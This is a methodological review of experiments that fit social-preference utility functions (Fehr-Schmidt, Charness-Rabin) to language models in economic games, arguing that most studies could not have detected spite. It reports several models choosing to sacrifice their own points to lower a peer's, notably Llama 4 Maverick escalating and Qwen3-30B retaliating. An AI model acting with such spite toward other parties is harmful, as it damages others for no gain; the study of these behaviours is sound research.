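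Some experimenters removed the fear by letting only one player destroy. Jeon and Mago report destruction rates of 0, 4, 11 and 15.5 percent in four such experiments. These rates are a better guide to human spite than a meta-analysis in the same review, in which people destroyed money at about 30 percent of their opportunities. They also distinguish the pleasure of destroying from the pleasure that grows with the damage. The weight g represents only the second, so it would misdescribe someone who enjoys destroying 1 point as much as destroying 5.

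All of these experiments paid people real money, which nobody can do with a language model. The review compares real and hypothetical stakes, and finds that real money slightly reduced the amount people destroyed but did not change how they responded to price or to differences in wealth. Hypothetical stakes may therefore be less of a problem than they seem, though the comparison concerns people, who have experience of losing money.

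### The competitive range of the slider

The social value orientation slider is a test from psychology that language models have also taken. It has six menus of nine allocations each. The score is an angle computed from the chooser's average payoffs:

angle = arctan((average other − 50) / (average own − 50))

Scores below −12.04 degrees count as competitive, scores from there to 22.45 as individualist, and scores from 22.45 to 57.15 as cooperative.

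Only one of the menus lets a chooser reduce its own payoff to reduce the other's. That menu is an upward-sloping line from (85, 15) to (100, 50), and the chooser is ahead at every point on it. A chooser that picks (85, 15) over (100, 50) gives up 15 points to lower the other's payoff by 35, which requires a g above 0.43 or a beta below −0.75. In another menu, the chooser can lower the other's payoff from 85 to as little as 15 while its own stays at 85.

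Across all six menus, a chooser with a g above 0.43 scores −16.3 degrees. A chooser with a smaller positive g scores −7.8, and so does a selfish chooser who breaks the tie in the 85-point menu against the other person. A selfish chooser who breaks that tie in the other person's favor scores +7.8. The cutoff of −12.04 lies halfway between −16.3 and −7.8, so the test puts mildly spiteful choosers in the individualist group.

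In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave the slider to eight models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. They switched off the models' reasoning and computed each score from the probabilities of the nine possible answers. Under two prompts and two orders of the options, every model's average score lay between 8 and 37 degrees, the range of the most common human scores. This is good evidence against strong spite in these prompts but weaker evidence of kindness, because a model that always picked the middle option would score 22.9 degrees and count as cooperative. A model could also give an occasional competitive answer and still average within this range.

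### Eight models against a rival

Ramamoorthy and colleagues gave language models more opportunity to do harm. In their point-allocation game, a model chose among four options that each gave points to the model and to a peer, another named model. It first chose without knowing its standing. The experimenters then told it that it was leading or lagging, by a marginal or a significant amount, and let it change its choice. Finally, they told it the peer's choice, which was scripted, and let it change again.

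Each of the eight models played against each of the other seven, making 56 ordered pairs. Four messages about standing and four possible peer choices gave 16 conversations per pair, or 896 for each of three payoff tables. The tables list payoffs as (own, peer) and label the options A to D.

| Option | "Constant gap" | "Increasing gap" | "Decreasing gap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 7), behind by 2 | (5, 7), behind by 2 | (5, 9), behind by 4 |
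| B | (4, 2), ahead by 2 | (4, 1), ahead by 3 | (4, 1), ahead by 3 |
| C | (1, −1), ahead by 2 | (2, −2), ahead by 4 | (1, −2), ahead by 3 |
| D | (−3, −5), ahead by 2 | (−1, −6), ahead by 5 | (−3, −4), ahead by 1 |

The labels don't match the payoffs well. The gap in the constant-gap table is constant only if one leaves out option A. In the increasing-gap table, the lead grows from 3 to 5 as the model's own points fall from 4 to −1, so the model can't maximize both. Ramamoorthy and colleagues write the reverse, that taking more points in this table also widens the lead. They place the conflict between the two aims in the decreasing-gap table, where the lead shrinks at option D.

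The increasing-gap table is the menu in which, as the first section showed, envy can explain a choice of (4, 1). Under the Fehr-Schmidt function, option A is worth 5 − 2α and option B is worth 4 − 3β. The model prefers B if

2α − 3β > 1

In one table, a chooser with β = 0 picks B if α is above 0.5. In the other two, the conditions for picking B are 2α − 2β > 1 and 4α − 3β > 1. An envious chooser with α = 0.6 and β = 0 picks B in all three tables, and so does a spiteful one with α = 0.5 and β = −0.5.

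Options C and D are more informative, but only in the increasing-gap table. There, C is best if beta is between −3 and −2, and D if it is below −3. These values are about as negative as the beta of −3 that Fehr and Schmidt thought implausible. In the constant-gap table, C and D offer the same lead as B with fewer points, so no value of beta makes them best. In the decreasing-gap table, C also offers the same lead as B, and D would suit only a chooser with an extreme dislike of being ahead.

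### What the three scores measure

Ramamoorthy and colleagues summarize the choices with three scores between 0 and 1. They describe the first, "self-first", as how much a model prioritizes its own points. Its formula is

(highest own − own) / (highest own − lowest own)

which is 0 if the model takes the most points it can and 1 if it takes the fewest. A high score therefore means that the model gave up points. The published numbers confirm this reading, since two models that always chose (4, 2) in the constant-gap table had a score of 0.125. That is (5 − 4) / (5 + 3), and a score that rose with the model's own points would have been 0.875.

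The second score measures the model's lead relative to the largest lead available, and the third measures how far the model lowered the peer's points within the range the table allows. Both depend on the payoffs as well as the choices, so they can differ between tables even when the model makes the same choices. The scores below are for a model that always picks B.

| Table | Own points given up | Lead | Peer's points lowered |
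|---|---|---|---|
| Constant gap | 0.125 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Increasing gap | 0.167 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Decreasing gap | 0.125 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

Ramamoorthy and colleagues report that the focus on relative advantage declined in the increasing-gap table and rebounded in the decreasing-gap one, where attempts to lower the peer's points also rose to their peak. A model that never changed its answer would produce both patterns. They also take a drop in the lead score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 to mean that these models gave less weight to relative gains when more was at stake. But both models kept choosing B, and the score for that choice falls from 1.00 to 0.80 by arithmetic alone.

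### Results by model

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B at every turn of the constant-gap table and kept choosing it in the increasing-gap table. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call them ethically rigid and note that their ethical explanations can mask competition. Claude described (4, 2) as a positive-sum outcome because both models gained points. But it rejected (5, 7), which would have given both models more, because that outcome would have put Claude at a disadvantage. Envy and mild spite fit this choice equally well. A habit of picking the second option would also fit, since B was second in every table.

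GPT-5-mini gave the clearest envious explanation. It turned down (5, 7) because that would leave it "worse off comparatively", and it turned down C and D because they gave it the same lead as B but fewer points. A spiteful model would have counted the peer's lower score as a reason to choose C or D. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5-mini both changed their choices in response to the peer. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe these two models as balancing their own points against their standing, and Grok 3 mini as putting its own points first.

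Mistral Small 3.2 had the lowest scores on all three measures. Ramamoorthy and colleagues say that it reliably chose B and gave fairness as its reason, but then its scores in the constant-gap table would have matched Claude's and DeepSeek's. Its lower scores imply that it sometimes chose (5, 7), the only option that scores zero on all three measures. Mistral may therefore have been more willing than the other two to let the peer end up with more.

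In a printed conversation, Qwen3-30B first chose A, then switched to C after learning of an aggressive move by the peer, giving up four of its own points. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call this spite and say that Qwen put relative position first. But B would have given Qwen the same lead and three more points, so a wish to be ahead doesn't explain the choice. Under the formula own + w × other, C beats B only if *w* is below −1, which means that taking a point from the peer is worth more than gaining one. Because Qwen switched only after the peer's move, retaliation is a more natural explanation than a general dislike of the peer's payoff. In another printed explanation, DeepSeek also cites matching a peer's competitive move, but it wrongly claims that payoffs of −3 for itself and −4 for the peer leave the peer one point ahead. Some harmful choices may thus come from errors in comparing negative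 numbers.

Llama 4 Maverick is the only one of the eight models that Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe as persistently destructive. In the increasing-gap table, it moved from moderate options to ones that heavily penalized the peer and lowered its own payoff. If those choices reflect its preferences over payoffs, its beta must be below −2. However, the model escalated during a conversation in which it had been told that it was behind or that the peer had made a hostile choice, and the system prompt presented the task as a 100-point evaluation. The published scores average over turns, so they don't show how often Llama chose C or D before it was told anything about the peer. Those first choices would be the best evidence of spite toward a peer that had done nothing.

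The game could test for spite more sharply if every option put the model ahead, because envy could not then affect the choice. If the number of points the model had to give up for each point of harm also varied between menus, its choices would bracket beta within a plausible range. The present tables have no menus that test for anything between mild envy and a beta of −2.

### Punishing low contributors

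Experiments on costly punishment also let a model give up points to lower someone else's, but the target has usually behaved badly. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares models that reason at length before answering with versions that don't. In the second-party game, the model could punish a player who had failed to cooperate with it. In the third-party game, the player had failed to cooperate with someone else. The table shows how many times each model punished in 100 trials.

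| Model | Second-party | Third-party |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 | 100 |

The reasoning versions from OpenAI and Google punished less in both games, while those from DeepSeek and Anthropic punished less in the second-party game but more in the third-party one. Li and Shirado interpret punishment as helping to enforce cooperative norms. GPT-4o's results support that interpretation, since a model that simply disliked other players' payoffs would have had little reason to punish 98 times in one game and 13 in the other. Gemini 2.0 Flash's results are harder to interpret because it punished every time and neither game offered it a cooperative player to punish. Its choices are consistent with either a wish to enforce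 norms or a wish to harm anyone.

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) included targets who had done nothing wrong. The model was shown a dictator dividing 30 points with a receiver, in splits from 15:15 to 20:10. It had 10 points of its own and could give up between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the dictator's earnings to zero. GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 all punished more often than people did. Their punishment jumped between the 15:15 and 16:14 splits, then stayed high as the splits became more unequal, while people's punishment increased more gradually.

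Neither spite nor envy predicts that jump. A model with a g of 0.2 would sacrifice up to 3 points to take 15 from a fair dictator and up to 3.2 to take 16 from a slightly unfair one, so it would treat the two nearly alike. An envious model would too, because the dictator is 5 points ahead of it in one case and 6 in the other. The models seem to have responded to what the dictator did. The reciprocity term in Charness and Rabin's function represents such a response, but a fixed weight doesn't. Macé and colleagues count this kind of vengefulness toward unfair players as a form of spite, although Liu and colleagues describe the models as strict enforcers of fairness.

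Giving up points also deterred the models less than it deterred people, and GPT-3.5 punished more often when punishing required giving up more points. If a model's willingness to do harm hardly depends on what it gives up, an exchange rate such as g doesn't describe its choices well. The models punished more often when asked to report their emotions before deciding, so the punishment rate depends partly on the questions that come before the decision.

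### Punishing generous contributors

A player who gives up points to hurt someone generous has no wrong to avenge or norm to enforce. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports such behavior in small models. Four copies of a model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family played ten rounds of a game with a common pot. Each player received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put in the pot, and every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player. After seeing the contributions, players could assign each other up to 10 punishment points. Each point took one token from the punisher and three from the target, who didn't learn who had assigned it.

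Teo measured how much more punishment a player received for each extra token it had contributed. Positive numbers mean that generous players received more.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | All rounds | First round only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

Three of the six models punished generous players more over the whole game, and only the largest clearly punished low contributors more. People in some societies also punish generous players, often in retaliation for having been punished themselves. Teo found no sign of retaliation in the models, because the punishment a player received in one round was almost unrelated to what it assigned in the next. Teo adds that the models with the strongest pattern already showed it in the first round, which is true of the 1.5 and 14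 billion parameter models. But the 7 billion parameter model punished low contributors more in the first round and generous players more over the whole game.

Envy can't explain why a player punishes someone more generous than itself. All four players get the same amount from the pot, so those who put in more end the round with less, and the punisher is lowering the payoff of someone who already has less. In the Charness-Rabin function, this requires a rho below −0.5 at this exchange rate. But the same rho would lead the player to punish everyone behind it as much as possible, regardless of how much each had contributed.

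A simpler explanation is that small models copy numbers. The prompt lists each member's contribution, for example 14, 8 and 11, and asks for a number from 0 to 10 for each member. A model that gives larger numbers to members with larger contributions will appear to punish generosity. Teo similarly suggests that the models target the most conspicuous contributor. The pattern varied substantially when the prompt called the points a fee or a deduction, and Teo regards the pattern as a secondary finding that needs replication. The program that read the answers recorded unreadable replies as zero punishment, so the models may have punished more than was recorded.

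Changing the prompt to list the tokens each member kept, rather than contributed, could distinguish copying from spite. A model that copies numbers would switch to punishing the low contributors, while a model that wanted to hurt generous players would have to work out who they were, but would keep punishing them.

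## What the fitted parameters say about language models

The largest set of utility functions fitted to language models comes from Cook and colleagues, who tested ten open-weight models from Mistral, Microsoft, Google, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI. They conclude that nearly all of the models they could fit dislike inequality more than people do. Their estimates can't be compared with those from other studies without conversion, and the game they used can't detect spite.

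In this game, the model offers Player B a share of a pot. If B refuses, the model keeps the whole pot, so a selfish player offers nothing. This makes it a dictator game, even though B can refuse. In a companion "pie" game, B picks which of the two shares to take, so selfish and fair players both divide the pot equally.

Cook and colleagues varied the size of the pot, whether they asked for a rationale, and the model's role. The model either advised Player A, played Player A in a game described from the outside, or was addressed as a participant. Each model gave about 120 answers per game, and they used a linear regression to separate the effects. In the pie game, every model's offers averaged close to half. The table gives the dictator game offers implied by the regression, as shares of the pot, with the fitted parameters converted to the usual notation.

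| Model | As adviser | As Player A | Addressed directly | Beta | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 1.53 | 2.09 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 2.32 | 1.75 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 3.68 | 1.10 |
| Phi 4 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 1.63 | 1.72 |
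| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 2.02 | 1.86 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 2.59 | 2.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 3.30 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no fit | no fit |

Scout and the two Mistral Small models recommended offering almost nothing as advisers but offered about half as Player A. An adviser has some reason to recommend what pays its client best, so this change alone need not be inconsistent. But the Mistral Small models also offered far less when addressed directly than when told to play the role of Player A, although the model was a player in both cases and the payoffs were the same.

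### Reading the estimates

Cook and colleagues swap Fehr and Schmidt's alpha and beta and report the parameters' natural logarithms. Their entry for Mistral Small 3.2, an alpha of 0.84 and a beta of 0.559, therefore converts to a Fehr-Schmidt beta of e^0.84 = 2.32 and alpha of e^0.559 = 1.75. Without this conversion, the values would look plausible for a person.

All the converted betas except Maverick's are above 1, a range that Fehr and Schmidt ruled out as implausible. Nobody has shown that OLMo 2 would throw money away to narrow its lead, as a beta above 1 implies. Its offers show only that its beta is above 0.5, because a dictator game can't separate beta from choice precision. For Mistral Small 3.2, a beta of 0.90, an alpha of 0 and a precision of 15.3 give every offer exactly the same probability as the published values, which include a precision of 3.4. The estimates therefore can't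 support Cook and colleagues' ranking of models by how much they dislike being ahead.

Maverick and Gemma 3 are the only two models whose results are consistent with spite, meaning a negative beta. The method could not have detected it in either, because it estimates the parameters' logarithms, which rules out negative values. Maverick's offers fit a beta of −0.1 and an alpha of 6.5 as well as they fit the published values. Gemma 3 offered nothing every time, which is consistent with any beta below 0.5.

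For comparison with people, Cook and colleagues cite averages from a 2022 meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi. They give these as logarithms, −0.86 for alpha and −0.71 for beta, which convert to 0.42 and 0.49. They don't say whether they swapped the letters to match their own usage, so it is unclear which number is the human dislike of being ahead. Either way, it is below 0.5, and eight of the nine fitted models are above 0.5. The data support the claim that those eight models dislike being ahead more than people do on average, but not the claim that their aversion is several times stronger.

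### Whether the preferences are consistent

Cook and colleagues call the models' preferences consistent because the share of the pot they offered did not depend on its size. The regression detected an effect of pot size in only two of the models whose offers varied, OLMo 2 and Scout. Fehr and Schmidt's function predicts that the best offer is the same share of any pot, whatever alpha and beta are, because multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies every utility by ten.

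A model that always answers "0.5" would pass the same test, because the prompt asks for a proportion and the model can ignore the size of the pot. OLMo 2 offered about half in the pie game and in all three versions of the dictator game, which is what such a habit would produce. The habit can't explain the offers of Gemma 3, which gave about half in the pie game and nothing in the dictator game, or those of Mistral Small 3.1, which as an adviser fell from about 0.60 in the pie game to 0.01 in the dictator game. For these two models, which did respond to the rules, changing the role is a harder test of consistency than changing the size of the pot, and Mistral Small 3.1 failed it.

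The second argument is that the function explains the choices well because the estimated noise is small. For Mistral Small 3.2, the noise parameter is 0.295 on a scale where the whole pot is 1. With 11 possible offers from 0 to 1, the fitted values imply that the model splits the pot evenly 59 percent of the time, offers less 24 percent of the time and offers more 16 percent of the time. That is a lot of noise for a model that supposedly has a strong preference for equality. We also learn little from a good fit because the function can rationalize almost any behavior in the dictator game, as Cook and colleagues concede when they turn to a job-search task.

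The models' explanations give another reason for doubt. Phi 4 justified an offer of 0.4 partly by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 percent. Gemma 3 wrote that it was betting the other player would take "something rather than nothing". Both arguments apply to the ultimatum game, but in this game a refusal gives the model the whole pot. If Phi 4 chose its offer for the reason it gave, the offer reflects a mistake about the rules, and the fitting program recorded that mistake as a dislike of being ahead.

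### Moving the offers

Cook and colleagues then tried three ways of changing the offers. One was prompt masking, which presents the same game as a different situation. In one version, a currency trader holds a position worth 100,000 dollars and can offer an institutional buyer a discount of *p*. If the buyer accepts, the trader receives (1 − *p*) × 100,000 dollars. If not, the trader closes the position for the full amount.

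Both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero in this version and in another about currency exchange. Other models' offers also moved toward zero, by different amounts. Cook and colleagues attribute this partly to the models no longer recognizing a famous experiment. But the masked prompts also replace a fellow player with a distant institution, and people, too, give less to distant strangers. The dictator game can identify only whether beta is above or below 0.5, and Scout's offers imply a beta above 0.5 in the ordinary game but below 0.5 in the currency version.

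Personas had less effect. Cook and colleagues drew 60 from Nemotron-Personas, Nvidia's collection of invented profiles that match the demographics of the United States, and collected about 25,000 answers from each of seven models. The choice of persona explained 65 percent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but no more than 6 percent in any other model's. The other models mostly kept their offers and changed the justification. For example, Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, defended an offer of 45 percent in professional language. Gemma 3 offered nothing without a persona but gave something with one. It gave less when the persona had studied business, education or a technical subject. Moving the description between the system message, which sets up the conversation, and the user's message changed Gemma 3's average offer by about 19 percent of the pot.

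The third method, control vectors, changes the model's internal activations. Cook and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent". They recorded the difference in activations between the two prompts, then added a multiple of it while the model was answering. Although they built the vectors from the currency-trading prompt, these also shifted offers considerably in the ordinary dictator game. Pushing toward self-interest moved offers toward zero, and pushing toward fairness moved them toward half. At extreme settings, even Gemma 3 made egalitarian offers.

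These experiments show how easily the weight on the other player moves between generosity and selfishness, but not whether it can fall below zero, because a dictator can't offer less than zero. A vector that made a model hostile would produce the same offers as one that made it selfish.

### Estimates from the ultimatum game

Ross and colleagues had earlier estimated the same two parameters for older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. They required each model to calculate what both players would receive from an offer, and six of the nine passed this test. Most of the six had a beta at or above the human level. Their alphas were below the human level because they accepted low offers that people tend to refuse.

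Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-7B. The model played both roles with pots of 2 to 10 units, 100 times for each configuration. They computed alpha from the lowest offer that the model accepted more than half the time, and beta from its average offer. Alpha was about 0.454 and beta about 0.542, which they compare with human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for alpha and 0.2 to 0.3 for beta. Giving the players male or female names changed the estimates only slightly.

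The fitted alpha of 0.454 doesn't match their report that Gemma-7B accepted any positive offer. Accepting 1 unit out of 10 leaves a responder 8 behind, so its utility is 1 − 8α, which is positive only if alpha is below 0.125. With an alpha of 0.454, a responder would refuse offers of 1 and 2. The beta is no better supported. Even a spiteful proposer may offer nearly half to avoid a refusal, so neither study could have found spite.

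### Menus with two options

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) gave models Charness and Rabin's menus in the working paper *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. The first version, circulated in 2023, used GPT-3. The current one uses GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model, each of which answered every menu 100 times. Without further instructions, Llama mostly chose selfishly and the other three leaned toward the largest total payoff.

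Horton and colleagues told the models to care only about fairness, only about the total payoff, or only about their own payoff, and the models made choices that nearly always matched the instruction. Rather than estimate rho and sigma, they then searched for the mixture of these three versions of each model that best reproduced the choices of Charness and Rabin's participants. For GPT-4o, the best mixture was 53 percent selfish, 37 percent total-maximizing and 10 percent fair. For the other three models, the fair version had zero weight.

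These weights describe the human participants as imitated by a model under instruction, not the model's own choices. The mixtures also reduced the average squared error in predicting human choices in a different set of games from 0.182 to 0.094. None of the three characters was spiteful, so the mixture could not have included spite. Horton and colleagues label one menu, the choice between (200, 800) and (0, 0), spiteful. Envy is enough to explain choosing (0, 0), because that choice destroys the payoff of someone far ahead.

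Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, used menus better suited to detecting spite. They tested two models from OpenAI, four from Meta's Llama family and two from Mistral. Each option gave the model and another player 0, 200, 400 or 600 points, and the menus covered every combination except those with two identical options. Five answers to each of the resulting 240 menus give the 1,200 runs per model that they report.

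They summarized the choices with a regression instead of a utility function:

choice = b₀ + b₁ × self-interest + b₂ × competition + b₃ × equality + b₄ × total

The choice variable is +1 if the model picks the first option and −1 if it picks the second. Each motive is +1 if it favors the first option, −1 if it favors the second and 0 if it favors neither. Self-interest favors the option with the higher own payoff, and competition favors the one with the larger value of own payoff minus the other's payoff. Equality favors the smaller gap between the two payoffs, and total favors the larger sum. The competition coefficient can be positive, and would be for a spiteful model.

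Some menus also test for spite. In 40 of the 240, the chooser is never behind and one option lowers both payoffs, as in (600, 600) or (400, 0). Only a strongly spiteful chooser would take the lower payoffs, because even in the most favorable case the chooser gives up 200 points to reduce the other player's payoff by 600, which requires a beta below −0.5. In another 48 menus, the chooser's payoff is the same in both options, so even slight spite or envy would decide the choice.

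The competition coefficient was close to zero in most models. Most gave a moderate weight to the total payoff, and Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B had an equality coefficient of about 0.4 to 0.5. The more capable OpenAI and Mistral models were less self-interested, while the more capable Llama models were more self-interested. Telling the models that the other player belonged to their group raised the weight on the total payoff by 0.19 for GPT-4 and 0.40 for Llama 3 70B. The results hardly changed when Leng and Yuan set the value of 100 points anywhere from one cent to 10,000 dollars, or raised the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8.

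This is the best evidence from a fitted model that ordinary prompts do not bring out spite, but the regression records only which option each motive favors, not by how much, so it can't give an exchange rate such as *w*. The competition variable also treats catching up and pulling further ahead alike, so a positive coefficient alone could not have separated envy from spite. Seven of the eight models were also less likely to help the other player after that player had behaved badly, and a weight measured with a blameless partner would miss that response.

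### A utility function with a moral term

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, added a third parameter to Fehr and Schmidt's function. It is kappa, a weight on what the chooser would earn if the other player followed the same strategy. They call this a Kantian concern, after the principle of acting only as one could wish everyone to act. The function is

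U = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if both act alike − α × shortfall − β × lead

The first term and the two penalties are averages over what the chooser expects the other player to do, so the experimenters also asked for those expectations. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o played 50 sessions of 18 scenarios, each in a fresh conversation. The scenarios were a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game, each with six sets of payoffs. Lu and colleagues fitted the function with a logit model, without limits on the parameters. The human estimates come from an earlier experiment by Van Leeuwen and Alger with the same games.

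| Parameter | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.035 | 0.16 |
| Beta | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Kappa | 0.054 | 0.10 |
| Noise, in points | 1.77 | 7.19 |

The prisoner's dilemma shows where the beta comes from. In the version with the strongest temptation to defect, the first player has cooperated and the second must choose between (45, 45) and (90, 10). Ignoring kappa, cooperating is better if 45 is more than 90 − 80β, so beta must be above 0.56. GPT-4o cooperated 90 percent of the time and people 15 percent. In the version with the weakest temptation, the choice is between (75, 75) and (80, 20), and cooperating is better if beta is above 0.08. There, GPT-4o cooperated 98 percent of the time and people 50 percent.

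People responded to the payoffs, and GPT-4o barely did. Its cooperation shows that its beta is above about 0.56, but a much higher value would fit equally well. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may follow a fixed rule of cooperating whenever possible. They describe their parameters as a summary of behavior, not a discovery of the model's true preferences. GPT-4o's expectations also fit poorly with its choices. It cooperated as first player 97 percent of the time but expected other first players to do so only 53 percent of the time.

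The fit allowed a negative beta, but only strong spite would show in the choices made in these games. In the most unequal ultimatum game, the proposer can split 100 points equally or offer 15 and keep 85, and a refusal leaves each player with 10. GPT-4o estimated a 36 percent chance that the other player would accept 15 points, so the unequal offer would earn the proposer 37 points on average, compared with 50 for the equal split. A proposer with those expectations would choose the unequal offer only if its beta were below about −0.5.

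OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in these games, although they accepted offers as responders in the ultimatum game. Lu and colleagues interpret this as rational, selfish behavior. Refusing to cooperate in the least tempting prisoner's dilemma implies a beta below 0.08, but that range includes every spiteful value as well as selfish ones.

### A negative weight that is not spite

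In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) fitted a social weight *w* between −1 and 1 to 800 agents, all run on Llama 3.3 70B. The agents' average weight was 0.21, compared with 0.34 for 764 people. The weight was zero or negative for 41.8 percent of the agents and 22.3 percent of the people.

The agents foraged in pairs. Each chose a location from 1 to 9, where a higher number meant a larger reward and a greater risk of attack by a predator. The pair then went to the midpoint of their two choices, and both received the same reward or loss, so an agent could hurt its partner only by hurting itself equally. Because neither agent could be ahead or behind, the alpha and beta terms drop out of the Fehr-Schmidt function.

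The weight *w* applies to the location an agent expects its partner to choose, not to the partner's payoff. A positive *w* means the agent moves toward that location, and a negative *w* means it moves the opposite way to cancel the partner's influence. For example, an agent that prefers location 5 and expects its partner to choose 7 can choose 3 to make the midpoint 5. Both a selfish agent and one that believes 5 is best for them both have reason to do this.

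Most of the difference from people also comes from agents that ignored their partner. The weight was exactly zero for 17.1 percent of agents and 4.6 percent of people, and negative for 24.6 percent of agents and 17.7 percent of people. Okada and colleagues gave the agents cautious, neutral or bold personas, and the average weight depended on the pairing. It was 0.00 when a bold agent met a neutral one and 0.39 when a cautious agent met a neutral one, so a single average of 0.21 describes neither pairing well.

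### How many studies could have found spite

The table shows whether a spiteful value could have appeared in each of the seven studies, which depends on both the formula and the choices on offer.

| Study | Models | Game | What they estimated | Could spite appear? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Six older models | Ultimatum | Fehr-Schmidt, computed directly | No, offers can't show it | Beta at or above human level, alpha mostly below |
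| Horton and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek | Charness-Rabin menus | Mixture of three instructed characters | No, none was spiteful | Mostly selfish and total-maximizing |
| Leng and Yuan | Eight from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral | 240 two-option menus | Regression on four motives | Yes | Competition near zero in most |
| Corazzini and colleagues | Gemma-7B | Ultimatum | Fehr-Schmidt, computed directly | No, offers can't show it | Alpha 0.45, beta 0.54 |
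| Cook and colleagues | Nine open-weight models | Dictator | Fehr-Schmidt with logit, in logarithms | No, ruled out by both the game and the logarithms | Beta above 0.5 in eight, below in Maverick |
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Prisoner's dilemma, trust, ultimatum | Fehr-Schmidt plus kappa, with logit | Only if strong | Alpha 0.04, beta 0.61 |
| Okada and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Foraging in pairs | Weight on partner's expected choice | No, payoffs were always equal | Average weight 0.21 |

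In the four studies that fitted Fehr and Schmidt's function, most models appear to dislike being ahead at least as much as people do. The studies used different games, which makes their agreement more convincing, but all four infer this dislike from equal splits or cooperation, which a model could produce out of habit. The estimates of alpha are below the human benchmark in three of the studies and far above it in Cook and colleagues' results. In a dictator game, alpha affects only offers of more than half, so those high values mainly reflect how rarely the models gave away most of the pot. The human benchmarks for alpha also range from 0.16 to 1.0, so whether a model looks more or less envious than people can depend on which benchmark is used.

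Two of the seven studies could have detected spite, and only Leng and Yuan's could have detected a mild form. Neither study found any. That result covers GPT-4o and eight models released between 2023 and 2024. For the other models, the published parameters can rule out spite only where generous behavior already does. They can't distinguish selfishness from spite in the models that kept everything, where the question matters most.

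## Telling random choice from inconsistency and from a wrong formula

A fitted beta can summarize a model's choices badly because the replies vary at random, because they contradict one another so that no utility function fits them, or because they follow a consistent ranking that the chosen formula can't represent. In a logit fit, all three lower the estimated choice precision, so a low estimate doesn't show which one is responsible.

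A wrong formula is the easiest of the three to miss. Suppose that a model will always give up one point to lower the other player's payoff by any amount, but will never give up two. It takes (9, 9) and (9, 4) over (10, 10), but prefers (10, 10) to (8, 1). These choices are consistent with each other, and the pleasure of destroying that Jeon and Mago describe would produce them. A beta between −0.29 and −0.2 explains the choices involving (9, 4) and (8, 1), but no beta explains the choice of (9, 9), where the payoffs are equal and the model gets less than in (10, 10). The fitting program would treat that choice as an error, however often the model repeated it.

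### Repeating and rearranging the menu

Sending the same prompt many times shows how much the replies vary by chance. To test whether they also depend on the layout, the experimenter has to swap the options' order and their labels, because the layout is the same in every repeat.

Buchanan and Foster presented every menu in both orders. For each order they took the log-odds of the first label over the second, then halved the difference between the two values. The subtraction cancels any bonus for being listed first, which has the same sign in both orders, and keeps the preference between the options, which changes sign.

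Suppose a model's token score is 0.2 higher for (10, 10) than for (9, 4), and whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 0.5. At temperature 1, the model takes (9, 4) in 57 percent of replies when it comes first and 33 percent when it comes second. The log-odds of taking (9, 4) are 0.3 and −0.7. Their average is −0.2, which is the score of (9, 4) minus the score of (10, 10) without the bonus.

At temperature 0, the same model takes (9, 4) every time when that option is listed first and never when it is listed second. An experimenter who always lists it first would see 100 identical harmful choices and conclude that beta is below −0.2, although the model slightly prefers (10, 10). Lowering the temperature therefore hides how close the choice is and lets a small effect of order decide every answer. Wording can also matter at low temperature. Chen and colleagues' baseline temperature was 0,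 and GPT-3.5 was still much less consistent when they reworded the exchange rates.

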